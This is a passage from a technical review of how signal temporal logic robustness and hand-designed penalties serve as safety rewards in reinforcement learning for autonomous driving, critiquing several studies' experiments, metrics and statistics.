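When robustness was the only reward, the critic's value estimates were misleading about the destination. Suppose a car obeys the law and receives a steady robustness reward of 0.5 at each step, with a discount factor of 0.99. Its value is 31.7 with 100 steps left but only 4.8 with 10 steps left, because fewer rewards remain. The planner treats high value as low cost, so it would favour trajectories that keep the car away from its goal. If the car broke the law and received a steady −0.5, the value would rise from −31.7 to −4.8, and the planner would favour finishing quickly.

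Huang and colleagues corrected this with a second reward for the distance covered and the rate of progress. For all three rules, the total reward is 10 times the robustness plus 8 times the progress reward. The preprint doesn't explain these weights, although Huang and colleagues trained the critics separately partly to avoid tuning weights before training. A planner that uses several critics at once needs further weights to combine them. Huang and colleagues also rank the rules, with safe distance first, the no-overtaking sign second and the rule about driving faster than traffic on the left last. They report results for each rule separately, so the results don't show whether the planner would follow this order when rules conflict.

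### What the critics learned

One measure of training was *explained variance*, which compares the critic's predictions with the returns the car collected. It is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than a constant. For the safe-distance rule, explained variance rose from 0 to about 0.9. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model became better at ensuring long-term compliance, but a critic can predict the returns of a policy that drives badly just as accurately. However, the mean episode reward for the same rule fell from about 300 to 150 early in training and stayed there. They suggest early overfitting as a possible cause.

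For the no-overtaking rule, the mean reward rose from near 0 to about 300. Huang and colleagues tested this critic by making a heatmap of its value for a car at each point of a road with a sign at 300 metres. They made a second heatmap for a planner that evaluates only the rule's current robustness.

| | Robustness alone | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the sign enters the calculation | 50 m | 100 m |
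| Distance at which the score starts to fall | 50 m | about 70 m |
| Left lane compared with right lane | both change at the same distance | left lane changes earlier |

The difference between 70 and 50 metres is weak evidence of foresight. The robustness planner couldn't respond earlier because Huang and colleagues had set its detection range to 50 metres, while the critic received the distance to the sign from 100 metres away. At 25 metres per second, the speed in the other heatmaps, the extra 20 metres give 0.8 seconds more notice, which an engineer could also get by raising the detection range.

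The critic's values differ between lanes, reflecting the fact that a car on the left needs more road to move over than one already near the right lane. A longer detection range alone wouldn't produce that pattern. The safe-distance critic shows a similar effect, with low values directly behind other vehicles and also beside those positions, where a lane change could create a conflict.

Learning was unstable for the rule about passing traffic on the left. Explained variance fluctuated during training, and the heatmap was erratic. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the number of interactions between vehicles. They propose more data, longer training and further inputs such as relative velocity, although they already list relative velocity as an input. Another cause may be that the critic's network links each vehicle to at most its three nearest neighbours within 50 metres. In dense traffic,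 information about a slow vehicle further up the left lane may therefore arrive only indirectly or not at all.

The preprint concludes that the method outperforms the planner without learning, but it supports this only with heatmaps and learning curves. It reports no violation rate or collision rate for either planner. A direct test would give both planners the same detection range, run them through the same scenarios, and count how often each passed the sign in the wrong lane. Collision rates would still provide little evidence about the reward, because the planner discards colliding trajectories before it uses the critic.

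### Cruise control with a learned model

The controller in the earlier cruise-control study by Kapoor and colleagues plans with a learned model, without a critic or a trained policy. A neural network first learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, using 400 simulated drives with random actions. During a drive, an optimiser generates sequences of future actions, the network predicts the trajectory for each sequence, and a monitor computes the trajectory's robustness. The controller carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again at the next step. Each plan takes seven rounds of 500 sequences.

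This arrangement does not have to turn the score of a whole trajectory into a reward at each step, because the optimiser compares whole trajectories. However, it requires computation during the drive and plans only a short way ahead (two steps for cruise control).

The car in front accelerated and braked erratically to try to cause a crash. The rule was "eventually always, the gap is between 15 and 50". The margin is the gap's distance from the nearer limit, so robustness can be at most 17.5, when the gap is 32.5. Over 30 runs, the mean robustness was 7.679, with a spread of 5.47. Kapoor and colleagues report that robustness was consistently positive and that the following car stayed well within the limits.

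The formula supports a much weaker conclusion than that, because its robustness on any finite recording is the margin at the final step. Suppose the gaps in a four-step drive are 40, 5, 20 and 30, so that the margins are 10, −10, 5 and 15. "Eventually always" takes the lowest margin from each step to the end, which gives −10, −10, 5 and 15, and then the largest of these, 15. The result is always the last margin because every stretch that runs to the end includes the last step, so none can score higher than that step's margin, and the stretch containing only the last step scores exactly that.

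The score of 7.679 therefore reflects only the final gap between the cars. A gap of half a metre earlier in the drive would not have changed it. Each plan is likewise scored only on the predicted gap after two steps. To include a safety rule, the designer would have to add a requirement such as "always, the gap is at least 2 metres". The task was to follow a driver who was trying to cause a crash, but Kapoor and colleagues do not report a collision rate or compare their controller with any other.

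The same study includes a parking task, in which the car must eventually come within 0.02 of the target position along both axes of the simulator's map. The highest possible robustness is 0.02, and the controller averaged 0.0169, so it came very near the target. But the formula doesn't include the car's heading or any obstacles, and it doesn't require the car to stop, so a car that drove across the target at an angle would satisfy it.

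Later planners also combine STL with sampling. *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses path integral control, which draws many random control sequences and averages them, giving more weight to the better ones. Kapoor and colleagues' optimiser instead searches for a single best sequence.

### Searching for a dangerous leader

A policy can look safe because its training never included a hard case. *Falsification* automatically searches for starting conditions and behaviour of other vehicles that make a given controller violate a given formula. Robustness guides the search, since a drive with a lower robustness score is closer to a violation.

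Wang, Nair and Althoff, in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, make the search for failures part of training. They use a single lane with one car ahead and require that the following car never collide or drive in reverse. They first train the policy for 200,000 steps in ordinary traffic, then regularly search for starting positions, speeds and acceleration patterns of the lead car that make the current policy violate these requirements. The search samples a batch of lead-car behaviours, simulates them, and concentrates the next batch around those with the lowest robustness. The policy then continues training on the cases found.

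The policy itself never receives robustness as a reward. Wang and colleagues trained two systems with hand-designed rewards. A braking assistant gets −1 for a collision or for reversing, and 0 otherwise. An adaptive cruise control gets the same penalties and two smaller ones, for following too closely and for driving more slowly than the lead car. The penalty for following too closely is

−0.1 × e^(−5 × gap / safe distance)

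when the gap is below the safe distance. At half the safe distance it is only −0.008, but it approaches −0.1 as the gap closes.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO alone and with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL). In RARL, a second neural network controls the lead car and earns a reward whenever the driving policy is penalised. They trained ten policies per method with different random seeds and tested them on 28,037 scenarios in which the lead car's acceleration came from highD. To make the scenarios longer, they cut each acceleration signal to ten seconds and appended a reversed copy. In a second test, the lead car accelerated and braked at random.

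| Collision rate | PPO | RARL | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking assistant, highD | 4.59% | 2.70% | 0.015% |
| Braking assistant, random | 6.05% | 3.59% | 0.025% |
| Cruise control, highD | 0.24% | 0.17% | 0 |
| Cruise control, random | 0.33% | 0.26% | 0 |

For the braking assistant on highD, these rates correspond to about 1,290 collisions with PPO, 760 with RARL and 4 with falsification in 28,037 scenarios. Reversing was rare with every method and rarest with falsification. If the scenarios were independent, the zeros for cruise control are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1 in 9,300.

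Wang and colleagues explain the advantage over RARL by saying that an adversarial network is trained to find situations with low rewards, which aren't necessarily dangerous. This is plausible for cruise control, where driving too slowly also lowers the reward. It can't be the whole explanation for the braking assistant, which is penalized only for collisions and reversing. Its adversarial network gets no signal until it causes a violation, while the falsification search can use robustness to compare near misses. This advantage over a collision indicator is also the reason for using robustness as a reward, but here it helps the opponent rather than the learning agent.

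The comparison counts training steps but not the simulations run by the falsification search, so it understates how much simulated driving that method used. Wang and colleagues chose not to test the policies on falsified scenarios, because every policy is bound to get low rewards there, so the results don't show how the policies handle a lead car made to brake at the worst moment. The braking assistant is not penalized for standing still, and the paper doesn't report speeds or distances travelled.

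The two systems also allow an unplanned comparison of rewards, because they used the same simulator, algorithm and recordings and differed only in the reward. With PPO alone, the collision rate on highD was 4.59% for the braking assistant and 0.24% for cruise control, about 19 times lower. Hand-designed terms that act before a crash can therefore greatly reduce collisions. The distance and speed terms were introduced at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

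*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a more recent related paper, uses large language models to draft the STL formulas that define its scenarios.

### Events on a simulated highway

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use robustness to trigger rewards whose sizes the designer sets. In their highway test, the policy can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing, and it receives the positions and speeds of the four closest vehicles ahead. The highway-env simulator's own reward combines speed and collisions. The researchers wanted a car that also prefers the right lane, so they defined events such as these:

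- a vehicle ahead has been too close for 10 steps
- the car has driven at 25 or less for 10 steps
- the car has been out of the right lane for 10 steps

Slight and dangerous tailgating trigger the same transition in the reward machine, so the size of the violation doesn't affect the reward. It can still affect behaviour because the policy's input includes the robustness scores.

The machine can withhold the reward for speed while another vehicle is too close, but the designer still has to choose the reward values. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues trained policies with several values of p_left, the reward for staying out of the right lane, and tested them on 100 episodes after every 100,000 training steps. Lower values led to more episodes that satisfied the right-lane formula. Performance improved during training with every value.

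These results show that the machine's rewards influence behaviour in the intended direction, but the highway experiment has no baseline, so it can't show whether the machine is better than the simulator's original reward. The study does compare its method with plain PPO in a grid world where an agent must fetch a key and open a door. On the largest grid, the mean reward was 0.979 with the machine and 0.197 without it, over five training runs each. But possession of a key is either true or false, so that gain comes from rewarding the intermediate step and is not evidence for the value of a graded margin.

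The highway formula for fast driving requires only one stretch of 15 steps above a speed of 25, starting at any time in the first 85 steps, so a car that drives slowly for most of the episode can satisfy it. The definition of "too close" requires the sideways offset to be below 0.1 but, as printed, sets no lower limit. If offsets to one side are negative, a vehicle several lanes away on that side counts as an immediate danger.

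### Drones and differentiable robustness

Collision-avoidance tasks in the air use the same kinds of formula, usually with an added requirement to reach a destination. One task in *TGPO* (2025), which presents a training method for STL tasks, requires a simulated quadrotor to reach a target region at some time between 10 and 90 and to stay out of seven other regions from time 0 to 100.

Dominance makes such a formula difficult to handle with an ordinary robustness reward. Suppose a quadrotor gets no closer than 5 metres to the target and, on the way, enters a forbidden region by 0.1 metres. The target part scores −5 and the avoidance part −0.1, so the robustness is the lower of the two, −5, as it would be without the violation. Until the policy has learned to get near the target, a brief collision therefore has no effect on the score. A designer can avoid this by scoring the avoidance requirements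 separately or by ending the episode with a penalty on contact.

*SafeDiSTL* (2026) treats an STL formula as a constraint for several agents that learn together. For example, a payload must never collide with an obstacle between times 0 and 5. If the simulator's equations of motion are differentiable, a program can calculate how a small change in each action would change the robustness, instead of trying actions and observing the result. It works backwards from the robustness through the predicted states to the actions.

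With the exact minimum, this calculation would adjust only the actions that affect the lowest margin. *SafeDiSTL* uses smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum, which spread the adjustment over more requirements and moments. A sharp approximation spreads it very little, as the log-sum-exp examples showed. The calculation also requires differentiable motion, which limits its use because many driving simulators don't provide it and other drivers' behaviour can change abruptly.

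### Rules that give only a yes or no

Some driving studies base their reward on a logical formula but ignore the margin by which it is satisfied or violated. "Let Hybrid A* Path Planner Obey Traffic Rules" (Li, Patel and Büskens, 2024) uses Linear Temporal Logic (LTL), whose basic statements are either true or false. One rule requires the car to be in the rightmost lane unless traffic is dense, and the other requires a safe distance to the vehicle ahead during a lane change. Each violation subtracts 1 from the reward at that time step, which is otherwise 0. A lane change with 10 centimetres too little space receives the same penalty per step as one with 10 metres too little, so the reward is a hand-designed penalty triggered by breaking a formal rule.

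The policy chooses between staying in the lane, moving left and moving right. A separate path planner computes the trajectory and, together with an emergency stop, is meant to prevent collisions. Because a lane change takes far longer than one simulation step, Li, Patel and Büskens had the policy choose once every 300 steps and summed the rewards in between. They compared this with a policy that chooses at every step, and with one that also holds its choice for 300 steps but learns from all the steps in between.

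The policies were trained on an oval track, with the lead car at 1 kilometre per hour and the policy's car at 2. They were then tested on a map with a crossroads, using three random seeds per method. When the policy chose a command once every 300 steps, the car obeyed the right-lane rule in more than 85% of time steps in every test. When it chose at every step, compliance fell as low as 78% because the planner rejected many of the rapidly changing commands. With the third method, one policy hardly changed lanes.

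All three methods used the same LTL reward, so the experiment tests the timing of decisions. It can't show whether a formal rule makes a better reward than another penalty, or whether a graded margin would have improved compliance. Li, Patel and Büskens acknowledge that a rule-based controller with the same planner might do better in their simple scenario, but they argue that learning could be useful in more complex traffic. They also ran the system on two model cars and showed that it works in real time, but they reported no compliance figures for those runs.

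If the listed discount factor of 0.99 applies within each 300-step interval, the last 100 steps carry only about 9% of the weight in the summed reward. A lane change that ends in the wrong lane therefore lowers that sum only slightly in the interval in which the policy chose it. The researchers found training more stable when they averaged the rewards instead.

### Measured outcomes

Wang and colleagues reported the lowest collision rates in these studies, using robustness to choose the training cases and a hand-designed reward to train the policy. The studies that put robustness into the reward or the planner's objective mostly measured the robustness score itself or the critic's predictions. Shared tests would make such results easier to compare. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark with rules written in STL and scored by robustness, is one candidate, especially if researchers also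 report collisions and progress.

| Study and task | Use of the logic | Compared with | Measured outcome | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: highway rules | robustness trains a critic that guides a planner | planner with current robustness only | value falls about 70 m before a sign, against 50 m | violation and collision rates |
| Kapoor and colleagues: cruise control | planner maximises robustness | no other controller | robustness 7.679 ± 5.47, set by the final gap | collisions, smallest gap during the drive |
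| Kapoor and colleagues: parking | planner maximises robustness | no other controller | robustness 0.0169 out of a possible 0.02 | heading, contact with obstacles |
| Wang and colleagues: braking assistant | robustness guides the search for hard cases | PPO and RARL | collisions 0.015%, against 4.59% and 2.70% on highD | speed, results on falsified cases |
| Wang and colleagues: cruise control | robustness guides the search for hard cases | PPO and RARL | no collisions, against 0.24% and 0.17% on highD | results on falsified cases |
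| Gómez Ruiz and colleagues: highway | thresholds on robustness trigger set payments | other payment values | lower p_left gives more right-lane driving | comparison with the simulator's own reward |
| Li, Patel and Büskens: lane changes | yes-or-no rules trigger a penalty of 1 | other decision timings | right-lane compliance above 85%, against a low of 78% | comparison with another reward |

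## Testing against a hand-designed penalty

An engineer who already has a simulator and a collision penalty has good reason to add formulas and a monitor only if the resulting policy drives better than one trained on a competent hand-designed reward. How much a comparison proves therefore depends on which hand-designed reward is used as the baseline.

### Current hand-designed rewards

The usual safety term is still a sparse collision penalty. But *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, which covers around 100 papers that use CARLA, lists sparse rewards among the field's persistent problems. Other safety terms react before a collision. A time-to-collision term starts to grow when the time to collision drops below a threshold, while a graded risk term rises smoothly as the clearance shrinks and may also depend on speed.

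Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, a different team from the one behind the highway critic, retrained four published hand-designed rewards in one CARLA town. The traffic consisted of 20 vehicles, 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles. These are averages over three seeds at the end of training:

| Hand-designed reward | Episodes with a collision | Collisions per km | Distance per episode |
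|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for a collision, otherwise 0 | 8% | 130.8 | 14 m |
| weighted sum of speed, collision, lane and steering terms | 29% | 2.7 | 561 m |
| bonuses for progress and overtaking, penalties for collisions and leaving the road | 40% | 34.7 | 67 m |
| penalties for harsh acceleration and steering, plus a constant bonus | 82% | 1.7 | 672 m |

The policy trained with only a collision penalty hardly moves, though it looks safest in the first column of figures. On ten test routes it averaged 0.45 km/h and finished none of them. The policy trained with the weighted sum finished half the routes and crashed on the other half, at an average impact speed of 16 km/h. Outperforming the collision-only penalty is therefore weak evidence in favor of a robustness reward.

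### A graded penalty without temporal logic

Abouelazm and colleagues, in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, designed a much stronger rival. Their risk penalty for another vehicle or an obstacle is

P = [ ((|d_x| − c_x) / r_x)^p_x + ((|d_y| − c_y) / r_y)^p_y + 1 ]^(−4)

where d_x and d_y are the lengthwise and sideways distances between the centres of the two vehicles. Half their combined length is c_x and half their combined width is c_y, so |d_x| − c_x is the gap between the bumpers. The radii r_x and r_y set how far the penalty reaches. The exponents are 2 or 4, with the larger one for the direction that matters more.

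The program computes this penalty twice, once with fixed radii of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways and once with safe distances adapted from RSS, and subtracts half of each from the reward. With the published values (a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 6 m/s², and braking at 4 and 8 m/s²), the safe distance for a car at 5 m/s following another at 3 m/s is 7 metres.

| Gap | RSS margin | Penalty with the RSS radius |
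|---|---|---|
| 10 m | +3 m | 0.001 |
| 7 m | 0 | 0.06 |
| 5 m | −2 m | 0.39 |
| 3.5 m | −3.5 m | 0.78 |
| 1 m | −6 m | 1.00 |

The penalty thus contains nearly the same information as the robustness of an RSS distance rule. It differs in its slope, which the exponents determine, and it has no fixed value at which the rule counts as broken. The sideways part of the printed formula is not zero for a car straight ahead, although the table assumes it is. If both cars are 2 metres wide, |d_y| − c_y is −2 metres, and squaring it makes the penalty almost vanish even at bumper contact. The program presumably sets negative clearances to zero.

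For vehicles on crossing paths, a time-to-collision term replaces the penalty based on the RSS radius. The term is 0 at 7 seconds or more, 0.30 at 3.5 seconds and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less. It assumes that both vehicles accelerate towards each other. If several vehicles are near, only the most dangerous one counts, so dominance affects this reward too.

The other terms are a weighted sum. The car gets up to 1 point per step for progress, while driving style has a weight of 0.25 and comfort about 0.06. When an episode ends, the car loses 25 to 50 points for a collision, depending on its speed, or 50 for leaving the road, and gains 25 or 50 for reaching the goal. It isn't penalized for running out of time, so it can wait at a junction.

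Progress can outweigh safety in this reward. At a gap of 3.5 metres, half the safe distance, the car in the example earns 0.83 for progress and loses 0.39 for risk. Only the possibility of a later crash makes that position unattractive.

Abouelazm and colleagues trained policies with deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network, on seven CARLA intersections without traffic lights and tested them on three others. The baselines used the same reward with some terms removed. Every version appears to have kept the rewards at the end of an episode, including the collision penalty. A density of 1.0 means the maximum number of vehicles and obstacles, and results at 0.75 lie between those at the two densities shown.

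| Density | Reward | Collision | Left the road | Reached the goal | Route covered | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rules and progress | 42.5% | 23.2% | 34.2% | 57% | 2.75 m/s |
| 0.5 | with style and comfort | 35.5% | 0.2% | 64.0% | 72% | 3.26 m/s |
| 0.5 | with the risk term as well | 19.6% | 7.3% | 73.1% | 79% | 3.47 m/s |
| 1.0 | rules and progress | 61.9% | 16.7% | 21.2% | 43% | 2.42 m/s |
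| 1.0 | with style and comfort | 62.7% | 0.0% | 36.3% | 52% | 2.91 m/s |
| 1.0 | with the risk term as well | 38.8% | 12.8% | 48.4% | 63% | 2.78 m/s |

The risk term reduced collisions without making the car much slower. Averaged over the three densities, the collision rate was 50.7% with the style and comfort reward and 29.6% with the risk term. The 21% average reduction given in the abstract matches this drop in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 42%. But the policy also left the road more often. At full density, collisions fell by 23.9 points and road departures rose by 12.8, which offset more than half of the reduction in collisions.

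Abouelazm and colleagues don't report how many random seeds they used. None of their baselines includes a headway or time-to-collision term, so the results show that an early warning helps, but not that their elaborate warning works better than a simple one. A robustness reward tested only against a collision penalty would have the same limitation.

### Training without a collision penalty

Raising the collision penalty is the obvious alternative to a graded term. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the penalty sometimes matters surprisingly little.

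The reward in DriveVLM-RL uses vision-language models, which relate images to text, to measure how closely the scene resembles a description of danger. A more dangerous scene lowers the car's target speed. Huang, Sheng and colleagues retrained policies with this reward and two others, without any collision penalty, and tested them on the same ten routes, again with three seeds.

| Reward | Collisions per episode, with penalty | Without penalty | Routes finished, with penalty | Without penalty |
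|---|---|---|---|---|
| hand-designed, for smooth driving | 0.60 | 0.53 | 40% | 47% |
| image compared with fixed descriptions | 0.10 | 0.13 | 40% | 40% |
| DriveVLM-RL | 0.20 | 0.20 | 57% | 50% |

Each figure comes from 30 drives, so none of these changes is large enough to mean much. Hitting another vehicle also still ended the training episode, so the car lost any reward it could have received afterwards. Only collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles carried no penalty and let the episode continue. At the end of training, DriveVLM-RL still had such a collision in 27% of episodes, compared with 33% and 34% for the other rewards. The claim that the policy learns to avoid collisions from the images alone is therefore too strong.

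In *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026) deliberately rely on lost future reward to discourage collisions. The reward is 5T² per step, where T is the throttle from 0 to 1, minus 2 whenever the steering jerks from one extreme to the other. A collision ends the episode without a penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, full throttle forever is worth 5 / (1 − 0.99) = 500, so a crash can forfeit at most 500. They argue that an explicit penalty makes a policy timid, and they set up a comparison with a penalty of 1. That adds only 0.2% to a loss of 500, so the comparison gives little evidence about penalties of the usual size.

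Losing future reward deters a crash only if that reward is positive, which it wasn't in the earlier example of dense traffic.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), the same group applied this reward to collision avoidance. They trained one policy to overtake 15 simulated race cars and another to drive against the flow of those cars. They then tested both on a one-tenth-scale car at a model intersection, where a second car approached at 1 m/s, and compared them with a conventional planner. Each figure is the share of ten trials without a collision.

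| Controller | From the right | Head-on | From the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| planner | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| trained to overtake | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| trained against the flow | 80% | 60% | 70% |

The policies learned some avoidance without a collision penalty, but even the better one crashed in 9 of 30 trials. Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues didn't test a policy trained with a penalty, so the experiment can't show whether leaving it out helped. Ten trials is also a very small sample. The largest difference from the planner was six successes against one, and if the two controllers were equally good, a difference at least that extreme would have about a 6% probability under an exact test.

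A robot-arm study offers the clearest evidence on what a graded term adds. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach a goal past two pillars that its policy could not observe. Within 8 centimetres of a pillar, the reward subtracts

1.5 × ((0.08 − clearance) / 0.08)²

with the clearance in metres. This is a margin capped at zero and then squared, for the rule "the clearance is always at least 8 centimetres". It isn't potential-based shaping, so it can alter which policy is best.

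| Reward | Clearance in training conditions | Safe arrivals, 30 mm pillars (as trained) | Safe arrivals, 55 mm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| collision penalty of 0.2 per step | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| collision penalty of 5 per step | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| collision penalty of 10 per step | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| penalty of 0.2 and the graded term | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The pillar sizes are radii. Without the graded term, a small penalty per step favours the shortest path, so the arm learned to skim the pillar. Making the contact penalty 25 or 50 times larger seldom changed that. The graded term produced a wide clearance but made the path about 19% longer. The arm avoided wider pillars because of this extra clearance, not because it adapted to them.

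The figures from this experiment don't carry over to cars, because collisions didn't end the episode and the arm could pass through a pillar. But they show that a test can miss a difference between rewards. With pillars of the training size, the rewards with and without the graded term had almost the same success rate, and Hao found no significant difference between them over 30 seeds.

### Which rewards to compare

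A useful test trains at least four policies with the same progress and comfort terms and a different safety term:

| Safety term | Gives a warning before a crash | Uses the formula | Uses the size of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| collision penalty | no | no | no |
| hand-designed risk term | yes | no | in its own form |
| fixed penalty while the formula fails | yes | yes | no |
| robustness of the formula | yes | yes | yes |

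If the robustness reward outperforms only the collision penalty, the whole gain may come from its early warning of collisions. Outperforming a hand-designed risk term as well would be evidence that the temporal-logic formula itself is worth writing.

The fixed penalty replaces the robustness score with its sign. This removes the size of the violation but keeps the rule, its exceptions and deadlines, and any memory the policy receives along with it. The ablation therefore guards against crediting the margin with gains that come from those other parts. The fixed penalty should match the graded one on average, because a difference in overall severity could otherwise decide the result. For instance, if a set of early training drives contains violations of 1, 3 and 8 metres and the graded penalty equals the shortfall, the fixed penalty should be 4.

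### What to measure

Every policy should face the same measurements, whatever reward it learned from. Neither returns nor robustness can serve this purpose, as the earlier quadrotor and robot-arm comparisons showed. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* names success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and a combined driving score as the most common metrics in CARLA studies. A test of safety rewards needs somewhat more detail:

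- Collisions per kilometre, together with impact speed. A rate per episode flatters a car that barely moves.
- The number of rule violations and the size of each in metres or seconds. A satisfaction rate alone hides the size.
- Route completion and mean speed, which expose the parked car.
- Jerk and hard braking. A policy can keep its distance by braking violently, which is uncomfortable and dangerous for whoever is behind.

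No such list is fully neutral, since the rewards also penalise collisions and violations. But a collision count at least doesn't depend on how heavily either reward weights collisions. Huang and colleagues' highway study doesn't include such a count.

How a metric is defined matters as much as which metric is chosen. The crash-only policy in the CARLA comparison collided in 8% of its episodes, which averaged 14 metres. That is about 6 collisions per kilometre, but the published figure is 130.8, presumably because it averages the rates of separate episodes, so a crash in the first metre counts as 1,000 per kilometre. Dividing total collisions by total distance avoids this. Likewise, Huang, Sheng and colleagues average impact speed over every control step during training but only over collisions in the tests, and they warn that the two averages can't be compared.

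### Equal effort and unfamiliar traffic

Each reward should get the same number of tuning runs, the same choice of learning rates and the same number of training steps. Otherwise, a difference in results may come from unequal tuning rather than from the rewards themselves. The unequal learning rates in LongiControl show how easily this can happen. Using one learning rate for every reward isn't always fair either, because doubling a reward's values halves the relative weight of soft actor-critic's bonus for random actions. The simplest remedy is to scale the rewards similarly first and then search the same grid of settings for each.

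Both sides of the comparison must also follow the same rules for retraining and for selecting policies. Hao used more frequent updates to retrain two failed runs that had the graded term, but retrained none of the runs without it. He discloses this and the effect is small, but it favors only the graded term. Picking the best of many saved policies by their performance on the test routes also inflates results. Using separate validation routes for selection prevents this.

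The final test should use conditions not used in training or tuning, such as harder braking, denser traffic, other road layouts and recorded lead cars. This guards against policies that have overfitted to one simulator. In its training town, DriveVLM-RL finished 57% of the test routes, while the policy trained with a smooth-driving reward finished 40%. In four unfamiliar towns, DriveVLM-RL averaged 5.8% and the smooth-driving policy 14.3%. DriveVLM-RL still had the lowest impact speed in every town. The designer should therefore decide whether route completion or crash severity matters more before seeing the results.

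### Seeds and test episodes

Suppose a policy completes 50 test episodes without a collision. If its true collision rate is p and the episodes are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 0.058. A policy that crashes in almost 6% of episodes would pass this test one time in twenty, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is about 6%.

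| Episodes without a collision | 95% upper bound on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a policy has no collisions in n test episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its collision rate is roughly 3/n. Comparing two policies is harder. If two policies with the same true collision rate are each run for 50 episodes and have three collisions in total, all three will come from the same policy about 24% of the time. A result of zero collisions against three is therefore weak evidence that one policy is worse.

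Running more episodes with the same trained policy doesn't show what would happen if the designer trained it again. Suppose ten seeds give nine policies that never crash and one that crashes in 20% of its episodes. With 50 episodes each, that makes 10 collisions in 500, or 2%. Treating the 500 episodes as independent gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 4%, while treating the ten policies as the sample gives 2% plus or minus 4.5 points. The second interval includes negative collision rates, which are impossible, because the usual formula fits such lopsided data poorly, but it better reflects the uncertainty about retraining. To account for this uncertainty, Hao computes intervals across seeds and checks the main comparisons with a rank-based test.

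Three seeds are rarely enough to compare rewards. DriveVLM-RL averaged 0.20 collisions per test episode across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.26 between seeds, so the usual 95% confidence interval extends up to 0.85. The interval for the smooth-driving reward, which averaged 0.60, has the same upper limit. The head-to-head table for HPRS uses ten seeds per reward, which is better.

### What the designer still chooses

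A temporal-logic formula saves the designer from inventing a separate penalty for every situation. The designer writes exceptions and deadlines into the rule, where a lawyer or a safety engineer can check them, and the monitor that computes the reward can also score the finished policy. The designer must still set most of the parameters, however. The risk-aware objective has 21, and a robustness reward for the same task would need many of them.

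| Choice | Risk-aware objective | Robustness reward with an RSS predicate |
|---|---|---|
| threshold for a safe distance | reaction time, acceleration and braking rates | the same values |
| growth of the penalty | two fixed radii and three exponents | the margin, with a cap and perhaps a smoothing parameter |
| comparison of different requirements | weights for each term | a normalising range for each predicate |
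| safety against progress | penalties at the end of an episode, weights per step | weights or a priority order outside the formula |
| time allowed for recovery | none | deadlines, and a window or memory |

The robustness reward has no exponents to tune, but its normalising ranges act as weights, so the tuning budget should include them along with the cap and the smoothing parameter. If the designer adjusts all of these by hand until the car drives well, the robustness reward is hand-designed in the same sense as the penalty.

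## What a robustness reward cannot ensure

A policy with positive average robustness can still break its rule in many drives. Training maximises the average over simulated drives, which does not guarantee that the policy will follow the rule on the next drive or in traffic that the simulator never generated.

### High averages with frequent violations

Suppose an erratic policy scores +10 in 60% of drives and −1 in the other 40%, while a steady policy always scores +0.5. The erratic policy breaks the rule in 40% of drives, but training on expected robustness favours it because its average score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6. Bozkurt and colleagues raise this objection, and they maximise the probability of satisfying the formula and use average robustness only for evaluation.

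Satisfaction probability has the opposite weakness. In a simulator without noise, it gives a policy no reason to prefer a margin of half a metre to one of a centimetre, but real brakes and other drivers won't behave exactly as simulated. Suppose the real margin differs from the simulated one by a normal error with an average of zero. The two policies then break the rule in these shares of drives:

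| Standard deviation of the error | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.5 m | 16% | 39% |
| 1 m | 31% | 34% |
| 2 m | 40% | 28% |

The steady policy is much safer if the errors are small, but it becomes the worse of the two when their standard deviation reaches about 1.1 metres, because a half-metre margin then gives little protection. A policy that always scored +3 would fail in less than 7% of drives even in the last row. Robustness also helps the search, as in Jones and colleagues' harder task.

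Capping the score keeps some of both advantages. With a cap of c metres, where c is at least 0.5, the erratic policy averages 0.6c − 0.4 and the steady one still gets 0.5, so the steady policy scores higher if the cap is below 1.5 metres. A sensible cap is about as large as the errors the designer expects. The exponential reward for "always" rules, which favours steady margins, also ranks the steady policy higher if β = 1.

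Even with a cap, the reward can rank a policy that breaks the rule often above one that breaks it rarely. With a cap of 0.5, a policy that breaks the rule by 0.1 metres in 40% of drives can average 0.26, while one that breaks it by 10 metres in 5% of drives averages at most −0.025. Many engineers would agree with that ranking, but it conflicts with a requirement to break the rule as rarely as possible.

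Bozkurt and colleagues reward margin through the satisfaction probability. Their reward machine treats each predicate's value as noisy and gives no further credit once the predicate is certain to hold. The assumed noise therefore limits how much margin is rewarded, and the designer can choose the width of the noise from measured errors. But the machine multiplies the probabilities of different predicates and draws new noise at every step. This assumes that errors are independent across predicates and over time. A badly calibrated sensor makes the same error at every step, and one wrong distance can affect several predicates at once.

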